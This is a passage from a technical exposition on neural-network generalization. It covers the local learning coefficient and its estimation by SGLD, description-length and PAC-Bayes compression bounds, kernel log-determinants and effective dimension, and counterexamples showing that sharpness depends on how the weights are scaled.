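A loss that isn't a product needs a change of coordinates first. Setting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns w₁² + w₂² into u²(1 + v²), but it shrinks areas near u = 0 by a factor of |u|. This factor adds 1 to the numerator, so the contribution of u is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before. Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable coordinates always exist, but finding them for a real network is usually infeasible.

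Lau and colleagues interpret the law in terms of bits. The number of bits needed to specify the acceptable region is −log₂ of its share of the total volume, which is λ·log₂(1/ε) to leading order. Each halving of the tolerance therefore adds about λ bits. At a tolerance of 1/256, specifying the region takes about 8, 4 and 2 bits for the three losses. The table compares these with exact values and adds a fourth loss, 100·w₁².

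| Loss | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | λ | m | Bits at ε = 1/256, leading order | Bits, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8.3 |
| w₁² | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 100·w₁² | 200 | 200 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 7.3 |
| w₁⁴w₂⁴ | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 0.7 |

The loss 100·w₁² is a hundred times sharper than w₁² but has the same λ. Its strip is a tenth as wide at every tolerance, which changes the constant c and adds 3.3 bits. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) give the general version in *From Global to Local*. At any minimum whose Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, the learning coefficient λ is d/2, and the curvature affects only the constant.

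Lau and colleagues prove that λ and m stay the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive constants, so it can change c but not λ or m. For example, measuring w₁ in units ten times as large turns w₁² into 100·w₁², which changes the sharpness but not λ.

Although λ is stable in this way, it describes only the limit of ever smaller tolerances. At a tolerance of 1/16, the exact calculation gives 5.3 bits for 100·w₁² and 4.3 bits for w₁² + w₂², the reverse of their order by λ. The logarithmic correction also fades slowly. For w₁⁴w₂⁴ at a tolerance of about one part in a trillion, the leading term gives 10 bits, but the exact answer is 7.

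Twice λ is another effective dimension. In the two-weight model it is 1, close to the Hessian count of 0.95, and for w₁⁴w₂⁴ it is 0.5. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) applies λ to the query and key matrices in a transformer, which determine which inputs an attention head looks at. The scores depend only on the product of the two matrices, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix and adjusting the other to compensate leaves the scores unchanged. If each matrix is 512 × 64, the pair has 65,536 weights, which can move in 64² = 4,096 independent directions without changing the scores. The paper's formula gives λ = 30,720 when the product has the full rank of 64, compared with 32,768 if every direction counted. When the product has a lower rank, the loss rises more slowly than a square in some further directions.

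The local learning coefficient is λ for a small ball around one solution. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that one has to choose the size of the ball, because the coefficient of a region is the smallest at any point in it. With the loss w₁²w₂⁴, a ball of radius 0.1 around the point (0, 0.5) has λ = 1/2. A ball of radius 0.6 reaches the line w₂ = 0, where the loss is flatter, and has λ = 1/4.

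### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

The definition uses the population loss, which is the average loss over the distribution the data come from, and a volume in a space of millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues replaced both with quantities that can be computed. Their estimator moves the weights randomly around the trained solution and measures the average rise in training loss.

1. Start from the trained weights w\* and record their training loss L(w\*) on the n examples.
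2. Choose an inverse temperature β, which sets how strongly the loss holds the weights back. The standard choice is 1/log n.
3. Take a small step that reduces nβ times the loss on a random batch, add a pull of strength γ back towards w\*, and add random noise. This procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).
4. Repeat for thousands of steps and discard the early ones, before the loss has levelled off.
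5. Subtract L(w\*) from the average loss of the remaining steps and multiply by nβ.

For the loss w², perfect sampling without the pull gives weights with variance 1/(2nβ). The average loss is also 1/(2nβ), so the estimate of λ is 1/2, which is correct. For 100·w², the weights spread only a tenth as far, which leaves the average loss unchanged and the estimate at 1/2. For w⁴, the estimate is 1/4. The spread of the sampled weights adapts to the shape of the loss, unlike the noise in a sharpness measure that adds the same noise to every weight.

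The pull towards w\* changes the answer. For a quadratic loss with Hessian eigenvalues hᵢ, perfect sampling gives

estimate = ½ Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + γ/(nβ)),

which is half the ridge count of the Hessian with a ridge of γ/(nβ). With 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,620. An eigenvalue of 0.001 then adds 0.41 to the estimate if γ = 1 but only 0.02 if γ = 100. A network with many small eigenvalues can therefore get very different estimates from the two settings, although its true coefficient has not changed.

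In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) varied only the pull and the step size for one trained model and got estimates that differed by orders of magnitude. They conclude that estimates are comparable only if they use the same settings, and that comparing an estimate with a theoretical value is difficult.

The estimate also depends on the temperature. When m is above 1, it falls short of λ by roughly (m − 1)/log(nβ). For w₁⁴w₂⁴ on the square, perfect sampling at nβ = 4,620 would give about 0.17 instead of 0.25. Cullen and colleagues suggest measuring at several temperatures and extrapolating. In language models, the temperature also affects which patterns in the data the estimate reflects. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, show under certain assumptions that the estimate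 does not reflect patterns below a threshold strength, and they call the inverse temperature a "resolution dial".

The sampling itself can also introduce errors. Lau and colleagues found that the step size is the most important setting. If it is too small, the weights never spread out fully and the estimate is too low, and if it is too large, the run becomes unstable and the estimate is too high or not a number (NaN). They recommend a γ between 1 and 10, because a stronger pull toward w\* outweighs the loss, and a weaker one lets the weights drift to places with a lower loss than w\*, which can make the estimate negative.

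A negative value can also mean that training has not reached a minimum. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates that where the loss has a constant slope g, the estimator returns −(nβ·g)²/γ. With nβ = 4,620 and γ = 1, a slope of 0.001 gives −21. Cai instead uses the variance of the loss during sampling, multiplied by (nβ)², which doesn't require subtracting a starting value. This also equals 1/2 for w², but it gives +21 on the same slope, so the problem remains. Random batches also inflate the variance. In small networks trained on MNIST, Cai estimated that batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected value midway through training.

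The best evidence that the method works comes from deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinear units in between. These networks compute only linear functions, but many settings of the weights give the same function, and there is a known formula for their learning coefficient, λ. Lau and colleagues' estimates closely matched the formula in networks of up to 100 million weights, after they chose the step size separately for each range of model sizes.

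Hitchcock and Hoogland ran a stricter test on the same kind of network, comparing estimates with exact values at solutions of differing degeneracy. Plain SGLD was accurate on average only at step sizes where a significant fraction of runs diverged, and its estimates were too low at the most degenerate solutions. Versions that adapt the step size for each weight did better and more often ranked solutions correctly. In a small language model, where the true value is unknown, plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers without warning. No theorem guarantees convergence here, because the standard proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly, which is false for deep linear networks with two or more layers. Estimates for real networks are therefore most useful for comparing similar models under fixed settings.

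### Codes for models and data

A description length is defined only relative to a code that sender and receiver agree on beforehand. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the lengths correspond to probabilities. An outcome with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so likelier outcomes get shorter codewords.

A two-part code describes a model, then uses that model to encode the data. Suppose the data are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, of which 100 are yes. Sending them one by one takes 1,000 bits. A sender could instead use 5 bits to say that the probability of yes is 3/32, after which the labels take 469 bits, for a total of 474. Stating the probability more precisely could save at most 0.3 bits on the labels, so adding a sixth bit would make the message longer. Flat minima save bits because their parameters can also be stated imprecisely with little effect on the length of the encoded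 data. Urdshals and colleagues use a two-part code to prove that λ governs the excess length.

A prequential code encodes the labels without encoding the model. The sender and the receiver start from the same untrained model. Both predict the next label, the sender encodes the true label using that prediction, and both then update the model. In the example, they might predict yes with probability (yes labels so far + 1)/(labels so far + 2). The total again comes to about 474 bits, whatever the order of the labels. For a neural network, two-part and prequential codes can have very different lengths. A network with millions of weights may take many bits to write down, but the prequential code for the labels can still be short if the network predicts well after few examples. The prequential length depends on how fast the training procedure learns, whereas the first part of a two-part code depends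 only on the final model.

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string and then stops. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, and fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by ten bits or more. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but any working compression of a string gives an upper bound on it.

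The choice of code can affect description length more than the choice of model does. Either of the two random tables in the earlier example takes about a million bits to write down, but if sender and receiver have already agreed on the pair, one bit is enough to identify which table it is.

### From code length to a bound

A short code gives a guarantee about new data. If a model takes a certain number of bits in a code fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ

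gap ≤ √((bits·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The proof starts with a single model chosen before anyone sees the data. By a standard inequality for averages, the chance that its gap exceeds g is at most e^(−2ng²). Because there are many possible models, the total chance of failure, δ, has to be divided among them, and each model gets the share δ·2^(−bits). These shares add up to no more than δ, because the sum of 2^(−bits) is at most 1 in a code where no codeword begins another. Setting e^(−2ng²) equal to a model's share and solving for g gives the formula.

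For a model described in 10,000 bits, with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 26 percentage points. Lowering it to 5 points would require a model that fits in about 360 bits. The small Inception network from the random-label experiment takes 53 million bits at 32 bits per weight, and its bound is about 1,900 points.

Description length passes the random-label test. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from their images encodes those labels, so its description is almost always at least about 166,000 bits long. The resulting bound on the generalization gap is at least 107%, which is vacuous, as it has to be when the true gap is 90 points.

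The bound holds only if the code is chosen before the data are seen. Otherwise one could train a network on random labels and then invent a code that gives that network the codeword "0". The network's description would be one bit long, and the formula would limit the gap to 0.6 points when the actual gap is 90. The proof fails in this case because the sample determined which model received the large share of δ. One may still choose the model after seeing the data, or choose among several codes fixed in advance, as long as the description length includes the bits that identify the code. Identifying one of two codes takes one extra bit, and identifying one of a thousand takes ten.

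### Bounds for trained networks

To get a useful bound, researchers have to compress a network from tens of millions of bits to a few thousand without losing much accuracy. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used ordinary compression software and reported the first error bounds below 100% for networks of practical size. The paper calls these bounds far from tight and estimates that a network about ten times smaller, at 30 kilobytes, would give a tight one.

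In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) compressed networks much further by restricting training from the start. They set the weights to θ₀ + Pw, where θ₀ is a random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a short list of numbers. Only w has to go into the message, since the receiver can generate the rest. They rounded each entry of w to one of a few levels, learned the levels during training and gave common levels shorter codewords. For example, 3,000 entries at an average of 2 bits, with seven levels, take about 6,200 bits including the table of levels. With 50,000 examples, the formula then limits the gap to 21 percentage points. The length of w is another effective dimension, the size of the smallest random subspace in which the network can still learn the task.

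The published bounds use a related but tighter formula from the PAC-Bayes family, which replaces the code for one model with a distribution over good models. If any of 1,024 equally likely models would do, the sender doesn't need to specify which one, and this saves 10 bits. The table gives upper limits on test error in percent, so lower is better. Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing photographs.

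| Dataset | Best earlier bound, code fixed in advance | Lotfi and colleagues, code fixed in advance | Lotfi and colleagues, code based on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 21.7 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 49.1 | 32.8 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 96.5 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

The bounds in the last column are much tighter but explain less. Lotfi and colleagues used some of the training examples to choose the code and computed the bound on the others, which is legitimate. But the model learned from the first group already performs well, and testing it directly on the second group gives a bound about as good. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using the second group much like an ordinary test set. The researchers make this point themselves and prefer the weaker bounds for understanding generalization.

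When the code is fixed in advance, the bounds depend on structure in the data. Shuffling the pixels of the images made the bound worse, and starting from a network pretrained on another dataset improved it. The bound for CIFAR-10 is still much too loose to predict an error rate. It also applies to the compressed network, not the one people would use. Zhang and Louis develop this criticism further.

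The argument needs two changes to apply to language models. The standard inequality requires a bounded loss, but a language model's loss is unbounded because the model can give the true next word a probability arbitrarily close to zero. The inequality also requires independent examples, and neighbouring words are not independent. Lotfi and colleagues' *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) caps the loss by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into every prediction, and treats whole documents as the examples. It obtains non-trivial bounds for models with nearly a billion weights, and the larger models compressed better than the smaller ones. A follow-up, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), uses an inequality that allows each word to depend on the words before it. Counting words instead of documents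 makes n far larger, and the method gives non-trivial bounds for a model with 70 billion weights.

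## Theorems that tie the notions together

For a linear model with Gaussian weights and Gaussian noise, the description length of a set of labels has an exact formula. Its terms include the norm of the fit and a function of the kernel's eigenvalues. The derivative of that function is an effective dimension. The corresponding theorems for neural networks are approximations or one-sided bounds, and they depend on assumptions that often fail for real networks.

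### The code length of labels under a linear model

Suppose a sender and a receiver both know n training inputs, and the sender wants to transmit the labels. They agree on a linear model whose weights are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and they treat each label as the model's output plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Averaged over all possible weights, the labels then have a Gaussian distribution with covariance K + σ²I, where K is the kernel matrix of the inputs and I is the identity matrix. The code length is minus the logarithm of the labels' probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. (Because the labels are real numbers, the sender has to round them, but this adds the same amount to the message under every model.)

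The calculation is easiest along the eigenvectors of K. Let μᵢ be the eigenvalues, so that λ can stand for the learning coefficient, and let uᵢ be the component of the labels along the i-th eigenvector. These components are independent Gaussian variables with variance μᵢ + σ², so the code length of each is

uᵢ²/(2(μᵢ + σ²)) + ½ ln(2π(μᵢ + σ²)).

Ridge regression with a ridge of σ² recovers a fraction μᵢ/(μᵢ + σ²) of the component. The part it misses has a squared size of σ⁴uᵢ²/(μᵢ + σ²)², and the part it fits has a squared norm of μᵢuᵢ²/(μᵢ + σ²)². Dividing the first by σ² and adding the second gives uᵢ²/(μᵢ + σ²), which is twice the first term of the code length. In the second term, ln(μᵢ + σ²) equals ln σ² + ln(1 + μᵢ/σ²). Summing over all the eigenvectors gives

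code length = Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²/(2σ²) + ½‖f‖² + ½ ln det(I + K/σ²) + (n/2) ln(2πσ²),

where f is the ridge fit. The first term is for the residuals, the second is for the squared norm, and the third is half the log-determinant, the sum of ½ ln(1 + μᵢ/σ²) over the eigenvalues. The last term is the same for every kernel at a given noise level.

The table gives each term, in nats, for a label vector of length 1 along each eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1/4, when σ² = 1.

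| Eigenvalue | Residual term | Norm term | Half log-determinant | Constant | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.26 | 2.76 | 4.12 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.26 | 2.76 | 4.27 |
| 1/4 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 1.26 | 2.76 | 4.42 |

The residual and norm terms together add 0.1 nats for the easiest target and 0.4 for the hardest. The log-determinant term is 1.26 nats in every row because it doesn't depend on the labels.

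The formula holds even if the labels don't come from a Gaussian model. Zhdanov and Vovk (2009), in *Competing with Gaussian linear experts*, proved it as an exact equality for any sequence of inputs and labels. They obtained the same total from a prequential code, in which the model predicts each label from the earlier ones. For example, suppose the two training inputs have similarity 1 to themselves and 0.6 to each other, again with σ² = 1. The model predicts 0 for the first label, with variance 2. If that label turns out to be 1, the model predicts 0.3 for the second, with variance 1.82. Half the sum of the logarithms of the two variances is 0.65 nats, which equals the log-determinant term. If the second label is also 1, the squared errors, each divided by twice its variance, add up to 0.38 nats. If it is −1, they add up to 0.71. Each sum equals the residual and norm terms combined, as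 Zhdanov and Kalnishkan (2011) proved in general in *An Identity for Kernel Ridge Regression*. The log-determinant therefore reflects the uncertainty of each prediction, while the other two terms reflect how far the labels were from the predictions.

These terms can move in opposite directions. In the three-eigenvalue example, multiplying the kernel by 10 raises the log-determinant term from 1.26 to 3.68 nats and lowers the other two terms for the hardest target from 0.40 to 0.14, so the message gets longer. If the label vector is five times as long, the same scaling lowers those two terms from 10 to 3.6, and the message gets shorter. *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression* (2020) describes the log-determinant as a penalty on widely spread priors. Comparing norms under two different kernels can be misleading, because multiplying a kernel by a large constant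 makes every function's norm small.

Bayesian, PAC-Bayes and coding formulations of this trade-off are formally related, as *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) shows for linear regression.

The formula assumes that the kernel is fixed before anyone sees the labels, which is not true of real networks. It should still be a good approximation for very wide networks in the lazy regime, where the features hardly change. For a network that learns features, one can compute the same sum from its trained kernel, but the result is not a valid code length because it omits the bits needed to describe that kernel to the receiver.

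### The log-determinant and effective dimension

The log-determinant and the ridge count, also called the effective dimension, are sums over the same eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue μ contributes ln(1 + μ/σ²) to the log-determinant and μ/(μ + σ²) to the ridge count, and the second term is the derivative of the first with respect to ln(1/σ²). Flynn (2025) concludes in *Relative Information Gain and Gaussian Process Regression* that the effective dimension measures how sensitive the log-determinant is to the noise level.

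In the example, the ridge count at σ² = 1 is 1.5, so the half log-determinant should initially rise by 0.75 nats for each unit increase in ln(1/σ²). Halving the noise variance increases ln(1/σ²) by 0.69, which at the initial rate would raise the half log-determinant by 0.52 nats. The actual rise is 0.59 because the ridge count grows to 1.89 as the noise variance falls. Each halving adds half a bit for an eigenvalue far above the noise variance and almost nothing for one far below it.

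Two code lengths are also enough to recover the dimension approximately. Flynn's inequalities imply that if the noise variance doubles, four times the drop in the half log-determinant lies between the ridge count and twice that count. In the example, going from σ² = 1 to σ² = 2 lowers the half log-determinant by 0.45 nats. Four times this is 1.8, which lies between the ridge count of 1.5 and its double, 3.

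In the other direction, Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, write the log-determinant as an integral of the ridge count over all noise levels above the current one. A single ridge count does not determine this integral. At σ² = 1, a matrix with one nonzero eigenvalue of 8 has the same log-determinant as a matrix with two nonzero eigenvalues of 2, since 1 + 8 = (1 + 2)², but their ridge counts are 0.89 and 1.33.

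Flynn cites an earlier result that the log-determinant is at least the ridge count and at most the ridge count times 1 + ln(1 + μ/σ²), where μ is the largest eigenvalue. In the example, the log-determinant of 2.53 lies between 1.5 and 3.91. To find out whether the logarithmic factor occurs, Janz and colleagues found the largest value each quantity can take over all choices of n inputs in a cube. For Matérn kernels, which allow fairly rough functions, both maxima grow at the same rate. For the very smooth Gaussian kernel, the maximum log-determinant grows faster than the maximum ridge count by a factor of about ln(n/σ²).

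The derivative formula is an algebraic identity that holds for any matrix with no negative eigenvalues. It therefore applies to a network's trained tangent kernel and to its Hessian at a minimum, even where the code-length interpretation fails.

### Large samples and regular models

Now suppose the number of weights d stays fixed while the number of examples n grows. The nonzero eigenvalues of K then grow roughly in proportion to n. Specifically, μᵢ/σ² = n·hᵢ, where the hᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the average loss, with the loss measured in nats per example. If none of the hᵢ is zero, the half log-determinant is approximately

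(d/2) ln n + ½ Σ ln hᵢ.

The squared norm of the fit stays bounded, so to leading order, encoding the labels takes (d/2) ln n nats more than it would if the receiver already knew the best-fitting model. The curvature affects only the second term, which does not grow with n. The same expansion holds for regular nonlinear models, in which different weights always give different predictions and the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues.

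With 50,000 examples, the leading term is 5.4 nats per weight. Making one direction a hundred times more curved adds 2.3 nats to the total, whatever the sample size. This is the same 3.3 bits that separated 100·w₁² from w₁² in the volume calculation. For regular models with the same number of weights and the same fit, the leading terms cancel and the flatter model has the shorter code, provided the prior treats them alike. If the numbers of weights differ, a large enough sample makes curvature irrelevant, but that sample may be far larger than the one available. If all d directions are a hundred times more curved, the difference is 2.3 nats per weight, more than 40% of the leading term at 50,000 examples.

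Neural networks are not regular, and the expansion fails when any of the hᵢ is zero. For a linear model, the exact log-determinant is still valid. Suppose all n inputs in the two-weight model are (1, 1). Then K has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 2n, and the half log-determinant is ½ ln(1 + 2n/σ²). This grows like ½ ln n, whereas the regular expansion gives ln n for a model with two weights. The correct coefficient, ½, is the model's learning coefficient.

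### Code length for singular models

Urdshals and colleagues proved a version of the expansion for models in which many weight settings give the same predictions. It concerns redundancy, which is the length of the message minus the length it would have if sender and receiver already knew the true distribution of the data. They showed that a two-part code exists with redundancy

λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded term,

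where λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. For a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the earlier formula.

The proof constructs the code in four steps.

1. Choose a tolerance ε and a finite grid of distributions such that every distribution the model can express is within ε of one on the grid. The distance is the average number of extra nats per example from coding with one distribution when the data come from another.
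2. Give each grid distribution a codeword of length ln(total volume/V), where V is the volume of the weights that come within ε of it. Distributions that many weight settings produce therefore get short codewords.
3. Find the distribution that fits the data best, round it to the nearest one on the grid, and send that codeword followed by the data.
4. Set ε proportional to 1/n. The extra length from rounding then stays bounded as n grows, and the volume law gives the codeword a length of λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n plus a bounded term.

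The best-fitting distribution is about 1/n away from the true one, so a finer grid would lengthen the codeword without shortening the encoded data. A much coarser grid would shorten the codeword a little but lengthen the encoded data by more. One step of the proof is approximate, because the probabilities that define the codewords should come from the volumes of non-overlapping cells, but the proof uses the volumes of overlapping neighbourhoods. Urdshals and colleagues state that a careful choice of grid makes the difference small.

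The table applies this to the three two-weight losses, treating each as the excess over the true distribution's loss. The lengths are in nats at a tolerance of 1/50,000.

| Excess loss | λ | m | λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n | Exact codeword length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 1 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| w₁⁴w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The order is correct, but for the last loss the bounded term that the theorem leaves out is larger than the two terms it specifies. In a network with millions of weights, that term could be very large.

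The theorem requires the data to be independent draws from a realizable distribution, meaning one that some setting of the weights reproduces exactly. It also requires a finite set of possible outcomes, a model that never gives any of them a probability near zero, and a loss that is analytic in the weights. Realizability fails for real networks, since no transformer reproduces the exact distribution of human text. The message is then longer by an amount proportional to n. The volume law doesn't require realizability, so λ can still describe how precisely one has to specify the weights, but the theorem no longer guarantees the message's total length.

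When there are several minima with different losses, Urdshals and colleagues use n·L + λ ln n as the leading part of the code length, where n is the number of examples, L is the loss at a minimum and λ is its learning coefficient. The preferred minimum therefore depends on the amount of data. Suppose one solution has λ = 10 and another has λ = 50 but a loss that is 0.01 nats lower. The first gives the shorter code up to about 43,000 examples, after which the second does. The learning coefficient is thus one part of the code length, as the norm is in the linear-Gaussian case.

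Language data also violate the assumption that examples are independent, which Urdshals and colleagues call a "severe theoretical weakness". For pretraining, they suggest treating each block of text the size of the model's context window as one example, which makes the assumption more reasonable. They leave open whether the leading terms still hold for later stages of training or for measures of what a model can do.

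A separate, less formal argument estimates that rounding every weight to the same grid takes about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, where ε is now the acceptable rise in loss. Ideally, a whole grid cell would fit inside the region of acceptable weights, but the argument only requires the cell's volume to be no larger than the region's. For w₁² at a tolerance of 1/256, the region is a strip of width 1/8 and length 2, with area 1/4. A square cell of the same area has sides of 1/2, four times the width of the strip, and the loss inside it reaches sixteen times the tolerance. The formula gives 2 bits per weight, but w₁ needs about 4 and w₂ needs none. A code that can allocate bits unevenly has the length predicted from λ, whereas uniform rounding may need many more bits. A correlation between λ and how coarsely one can round a network's weights is therefore an empirical finding that the theorem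 doesn't guarantee.

Using the formula also requires knowing λ. Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ to be in the hundreds for language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, but they consider these estimates unrealistic.

### Hessian rank and the learning coefficient

The rank of the Hessian is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues, which at a minimum is the number of directions in which the loss curves upward. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, proved that at any local minimum of the population loss

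rank of the Hessian ≤ 2λ,

where λ is the local learning coefficient.

The proof changes coordinates near the minimum. If the rank is r, one can choose coordinates in which the excess loss is u₁² + … + uᵣ² plus a remainder that depends only on the other coordinates. The remainder is never negative, and its second derivatives are zero at the minimum. Dropping it can only lower the loss, which can only enlarge the set of acceptable weights at each tolerance, so λ cannot increase. The sum of r squares alone has λ = r/2, so the original λ is at least r/2.

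The three two-weight losses satisfy the inequality. For w₁² + w₂², the rank and 2λ are both 2. For w₁², both are 1. For w₁⁴w₂⁴, the rank is 0 and 2λ is 1/2, because the whole loss is in the remainder. The difference can be much larger. If the loss is the sum of the fourth powers of a million weights, the Hessian is zero at the minimum, so its rank is 0, but 2λ is 500,000.

Each eigenvalue contributes less than 1 to the ridge count, so the ridge count of the Hessian never exceeds its rank. At a minimum of the loss, then, ridge count ≤ rank ≤ 2λ, and a small learning coefficient λ guarantees that the loss curves in few directions. It doesn't limit how much the loss curves in those directions, since w₁² and 100·w₁² have the same Hessian rank and the same λ. The theorem therefore connects λ to an effective dimension, but not to sharpness measured by the Hessian's largest eigenvalue or trace.

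Muta and Imaizumi also calculate λ for a linear network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs, when the target needs only one hidden unit. The network has 26 weights, and the second hidden unit can be inactive in three ways. If only its output weights are nonzero, 2λ and the rank are both 14. If only its input weights are nonzero, both are 21. If all its weights are zero, 2λ is 14 but the rank is 12. All three settings compute the same function, so neither quantity depends on the function alone. This is compatible with the invariance of λ under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates, because no such change that preserves the loss turns the first setting into the second.

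The inequality doesn't require realizability, but it requires an analytic loss. ReLU units violate analyticity because their output has a kink at zero, while GELU, a smooth alternative common in transformers, satisfies it. In Muta and Imaizumi's tests on small networks, twice the estimated λ was roughly an upper limit on the number of large Hessian eigenvalues for GELU, with some fluctuation, but the ReLU results did not clearly support the inequality. The theorem also applies only at a minimum of the population loss. Training may stop elsewhere, where the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues and the argument doesn't apply.

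### A bound on the number of distinguishable functions

A covering number is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in a set is within a distance τ of at least one of them. Its logarithm is, up to rounding, the number of bits it takes to name a function in the set to that accuracy, so a bound on it is also a bound on a description length. Muta and Imaizumi consider the loss functions that a network can produce when its weights stay within a distance δ of a global minimum of the population loss. They prove that the covering number of this set is at most

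(1 + 2L/(τ − ρ))^(2λ)

for every τ above a threshold ρ, where L is a constant that limits how fast the loss on any single example can change. For example, if 2L/(τ − ρ) is 15 and 2λ is 10, the covering number is at most 16¹⁰, and 40 bits are enough to name a function. The number of weights doesn't appear explicitly in the bound.

The learning coefficient λ matters less to this result than the formula suggests. The proof derives the bound with the rank of the Hessian as the exponent, then replaces the rank with 2λ. Because 2λ is at least as large as the rank, the bound with the rank is always at least as good. The theorem does not apply to distances below the threshold ρ, which is proportional to δ². At those distances, functions can differ because of higher-order terms in the loss, which affect λ but not the rank.

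Muta and Imaizumi use the covering number to derive a bound on the generalization gap. Its main term is 96·√(2λLB/n), where B is the largest possible loss near the minimum. With 50,000 examples and L = B = 1, this term is 0.61 for λ = 1 and exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, for λ = 3. Another term, proportional to δ², does not shrink with more data. The bound is therefore vacuous for networks of practical size, but it does show that the guaranteed gap can be smaller near a solution with a smaller λ.

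Both results require realizability and an analytic loss. The gap bound also applies to a trained network only if its weights lie within δ of a global minimum of the population loss. Networks trained on real data are unlikely to satisfy realizability, and there is no practical way to check whether the weights are close enough to a global minimum, because nobody knows where those minima are.

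## Counterexamples in which the notions disagree

A complexity measure may take different values at weight settings that give a neural network the same function. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this fact to argue against the idea that flat minima generalize better. Their argument works even for a network with a single hidden unit.

### One function with two sets of weights

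Let f(x) = a·max(0, wx), with w positive. Multiplying a by 10 and dividing w by 10 leaves the function unchanged, so a = w = 1 and a = 10, w = 0.1 both give max(0, x). Suppose the only training example has input 1 and answer 1, which both settings fit perfectly, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(aw − 1)².

| Quantity | a = 1, w = 1 | a = 10, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 2 | 100.01 |
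| Trace of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |
| Worst rise in loss within distance 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Ridge count of the Hessian, with a ridge of 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Path product aw | 1 | 1 |
| Local learning coefficient | 1/2 | 1/2 |

At a perfect fit, the Hessian's diagonal entries are w² and a², so its trace is a² + w². This equals the squared norm only because the input is 1. With an input of 2 and an answer of 2, the trace would be four times as large. The tangent kernel at the training input is also a² + w², so its eigenvalue changes too. The learning coefficient stays at 1/2 because u = aw − 1 can serve as a coordinate near either solution, and the loss is ½u², which doesn't depend on the other coordinate.

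Dinh and colleagues proved that if a minimum of a ReLU network has a nonzero Hessian, the weights can be rescaled to give another minimum that computes the same function but whose largest Hessian eigenvalue exceeds any chosen number. In deeper networks, if the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has s weights, rescaling can raise at least r − s eigenvalues above that number at once.

Measuring flatness by the volume of the connected region of weights in which the loss stays below a given tolerance makes all minima with nonzero layers equally flat, because this volume is infinite around each of them. In the one-unit network, the region lies between two hyperbolas and extends infinitely as a grows and w shrinks. The local learning coefficient avoids this problem because it uses only a small ball around the solution.

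The argument shows that sharp equivalents exist, but not that training finds them. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps a² − w² constant in the one-unit network, so a run that ends at (10, 0.1) must have started with very unequal weights. Weight decay pulls the two weights towards equality. Among settings with the same positive product aw, the squared norm and the trace are both smallest when the weights are equal, and each is then 2aw. In this small case, the norm, the trace and the path product therefore rank functions identically once each function's weights are rescaled to minimize the norm and trace.

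### Measures of sharpness that survive rescaling

One reply is to measure each perturbation relative to the size of the weight. *ASAM* (Kwon et al., 2021) calls the result adaptive sharpness and proves that it stays the same under any rescaling of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged. For small random perturbations, adaptive sharpness replaces the trace of the Hessian with a sum in which each diagonal entry is multiplied by the square of the corresponding weight. In the one-unit network this sum is 2a²w², which equals 2 for both settings. In one set of trained networks, adaptive sharpness had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the generalization gap, compared with 0.17 for ordinary sharpness.

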